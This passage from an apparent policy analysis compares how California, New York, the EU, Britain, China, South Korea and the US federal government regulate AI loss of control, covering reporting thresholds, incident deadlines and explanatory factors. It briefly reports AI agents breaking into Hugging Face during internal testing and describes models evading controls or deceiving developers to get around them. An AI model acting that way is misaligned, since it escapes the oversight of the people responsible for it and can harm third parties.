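| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in California | No fixed number |
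| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Internal use of models | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Covered | Covered, but the Act's research exemption may limit this |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with the Commission enforcing the Act |

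IAPS, an American think tank, points out that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. If a model evaded control during those weeks, rules on released products would not yet apply. IAPS proposes a single reporting standard for all three regimes.

California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and Stix and colleagues note that these include loss of control. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

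The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met either condition, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI has not described the agents as deceiving it in this way. The European five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case much better, if the Act covers internal tests. So the law that includes loss of control in its definition might not have applied to the best-known example so far, though a clause about hacking could have.

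### Which differences between governments matter

| Government | Rivalry | Home industry | Institutional design | Expert access | Rules on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Moderate | Small | Product regulator with direct powers | Independent experts wrote the Code | Binding |
| Britain | Moderate | Medium | Research institute | Tests some models before release | None |
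| China | Intense | Large | Strong regulator, separate standards committee | Technical experts draft standards | Guidance |
| South Korea | Moderate | Medium | Research institute and a general AI law | Institute's own researchers | In the institute's mandate; general safety duties |
| US federal government | Intense | Very large | Measurement agency | Voluntary tests | None |
| California | Little direct role | Very large | Attorney general and emergency office | Expert panel reported before the law | Binding |
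| New York | Little direct role | Medium | Financial regulator | Drew on California's law | Binding from January 2027 |

These labels are rough judgements, but they are good enough to show that **rivalry** fits part of the pattern. The US and Chinese governments, which compete hardest, have avoided binding limits aimed at loss of control. California's companies face the same Chinese competitors, but its legislators are not responsible for national defence, which may have made it easier for them to act. Rivalry does not explain why Britain still has no law, because Britain is not racing China for supremacy. At most, it has an indirect effect there, through the wish to please Washington.

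**Home industry** explains the differences poorly, because California passed such a rule despite its powerful local companies. The size of the industry may still affect how strict a law is, since California mainly requires disclosure, whereas the European Commission can take a model off the market. Most of the companies that would suffer from that are American, so strict rules do less harm to Europe's own industry but can provoke the US. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump warned the EU of "a very big price", Soares reports.

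**Expert access** seems to affect whether an official text mentions loss of control more than whether it requires anyone to act. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also chaired one of the groups that wrote the European Code, and the panel that advised California discussed loss of control too. Governments also don't have quite the same evidence, because Britain's AISI sees unreleased models that most governments do not. That access should have made Britain one of the first to legislate, but it has no law.

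**Institutional design** fits these cases best. The EU already had a law on systemic risks when its experts listed those risks, so they could add loss of control without a new vote or agency. Britain would need an act of Parliament to do the same. China fits less well, because its regulator could have imposed such a rule and had not. Institutions also partly result from what governments want, as with the lack of an American agency for loss of control, so a good fit does not prove that institutions are the cause.

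Seven governments are too few to separate the effects of four factors. Even if each factor were only high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and New York's law is largely a copy of California's, so the two are not independent cases. The factors also occur together. The EU, for example, has a small AI industry, a moderate role in the race and a strong regulator, any of which could account for its rules.

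Changes within one place are more informative because much else stays the same. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, although California had the same companies and the rivalry with China continued. SB 53 left out the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, and the expert panel had reported in the meantime. The evidence had also grown, which may have contributed to his decision. In Britain, though, the evidence grew and AISI's tests improved between 2024 and 2026, while the government moved further from passing the law it had promised.
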